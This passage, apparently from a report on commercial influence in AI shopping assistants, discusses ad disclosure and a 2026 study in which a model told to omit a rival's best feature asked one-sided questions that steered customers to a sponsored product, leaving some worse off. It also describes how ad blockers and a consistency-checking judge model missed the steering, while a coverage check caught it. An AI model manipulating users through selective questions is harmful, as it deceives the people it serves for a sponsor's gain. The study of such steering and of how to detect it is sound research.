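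These effects are on how people value a book, so they don't directly show how disclosure changes trust in a chatbot. They do suggest a commercial problem for an honest platform, because clear labels make users more likely to notice the promotion, while a platform that hides it may lose little trust unless someone exposes it.

### Influence through a question

A shopping assistant can also favour a sponsor by choosing which questions to ask. Qiu and Mei mention Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions as one of the few deployed examples of steering what a user does next, though the company has reportedly phased them out.

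*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair A scores 9 out of 10 on the feature a customer cares about most and 4 for comfort. Pair B scores 4 on that feature and 10 for comfort. Their batteries are equally good. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The customer truthfully says comfort, and the assistant recommends pair B. Pair A would have suited this customer better, but the assistant didn't ask about the feature that mattered most to them.

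In the experiment, GPT-6 Sol wrote the simulated customers' questions, then made recommendations in separate sessions without being told which product had a sponsor. When the prompt said only that the platform would benefit from selling a certain product and that the assistant should stay helpful, the recommendations didn't change. When the prompt told the model to leave out the rival's best feature, it recommended the sponsored product 70% of the time, up from 40%. This left customers worse off in 12 of 40 cases and better off in none.

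The result for the mild prompt is encouraging, but it doesn't show that newer models would resist the cue in the flight test. Li used a small set of very similar product choices, and the mild prompt affected only the question. The stronger prompt gave an explicit order, so it shows what a platform could make a model do rather than its default behavior.

Software that looks for ads would find nothing in the headphone conversation, which contains no ad link, false claim or sponsored label. Even with ordinary ads in tool results, EasyList, a list that web ad blockers use, recognised only 4.5% of the links that *Ads for Agents* collected. Li had another language model check 20 of the conversations with one-sided questions. It rated every recommendation as consistent with what the customer had said, although five were clearly worse for the customer than the best option. When the same model checked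 whether the questions had covered both products' strengths, it flagged all 20 conversations.
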